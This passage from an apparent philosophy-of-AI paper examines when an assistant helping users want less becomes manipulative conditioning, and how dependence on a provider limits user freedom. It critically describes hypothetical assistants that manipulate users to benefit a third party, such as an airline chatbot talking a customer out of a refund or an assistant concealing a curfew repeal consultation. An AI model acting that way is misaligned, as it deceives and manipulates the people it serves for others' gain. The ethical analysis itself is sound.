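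Scoring by original wants can allow for this, because not minding about marathons was one of the things he originally wanted. The right response is less clear when the user hasn't asked, as with Ann, the would-be pop star who can't sing. The assistant could give her an honest opinion of her singing and let her decide whether to keep the ambition.

Four questions help to distinguish such cases from conditioning:

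- **Who put the obstacle there?** Nobody decided that the runner should have a bad knee. If an airline refuses a refund and its own chatbot persuades the customer to forget about it, the airline gains from the want it has weakened.
- **Can anyone remove it?** The user may be unable to end a curfew alone but able to do so with her neighbours. An assistant may also mistake its own limits for the world's. In the experiment with the broken booking tool, somebody could have repaired the tool.
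- **Does the user know about the change and endorse it?** She should agree beforehand, with a fair account of the alternatives, since a successful conditioner can usually get her agreement afterwards.
- **Does the option stay open?** The assistant should not cancel her choir membership while she is getting used to staying in, and it should tell her if the curfew ends. If no option exists, as with the runner, it should at least not hide a new treatment from him.

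The first two questions mostly concern whether giving up is a good idea and whether someone else owes the user a remedy. The third matters most for judging whether the assistant has conditioned her, because people can knowingly make a bad choice without anyone manipulating them. Asking the fourth limits the damage if everyone turns out to be wrong.

Helping someone want less can be right even when some of the questions don't get a reassuring answer. Other people imprisoned the life prisoner and could release him, but if his appeals have failed and he asks for help in caring less about release, refusing would be cruel. The assistant would make his life easier without making him freer, and it should still tell him if the law changes. The curfew resident may also want help in enjoying her evenings at home. If the assistant helped her but never mentioned that the council was consulting residents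 about repeal, it would be serving the council.

These conditions are hard to build into a score. Carroll and colleagues note that their framework cannot directly express a person's preferences about how her preferences should change, which are the subject of the third question. Since people disagree about which wants are hopeless, a developer would probably have to train the assistant to ask the user, and not reward it merely because the user gave up a want.

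### Options that the provider can take back

Even an assistant that greatly increases what people can do may leave them dependent on the company that runs it. Suppose a woman can do seven things by herself and ten with an assistant's help. If we count her open options, she has gained three. But the company can change the price, alter what the assistant will do, or close her account whenever it likes. Pettit holds that a person is free in a choice only if nobody has unchecked power over her options. On his view, she is not yet free in any choice that includes those three, even if the company is generous.

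A company can make her unfree by offering help that it might withdraw, because she may lose some of her original seven options while she relies on it. After two years of letting the assistant handle her letters, money and travel, she may be able to do only four of those seven things without it. The company then controls six of her ten options, and withdrawing its help would leave her worse off than if it had never offered any.

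How an empowerment measure treats this depends on what the designer includes. Heitzig and Potham's formula calculates a person's chance of achieving a goal by assuming the AI's help and averaging over all the goals that other people might have. If the model includes the company's managers among those people, it allows for the possibility that they will want to cut her off, even if they are friendly today. The slave of a kind master would likewise have little power by this measure, as republicans would expect. If the model leaves the managers out and treats the assistant as a permanent part of the world, it counts all ten options as securely hers.

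A developer could also measure what users can do without the assistant, at the start and again after a year. If they can do less after a year, the assistant is replacing their abilities as well as adding to them. Users would be less vulnerable to losing a service if the law required companies to give notice before withdrawing it, or if users could move their records to a competitor or run a similar model on their own computers. A company could still leave, but it would have less power over what its former users could do next.
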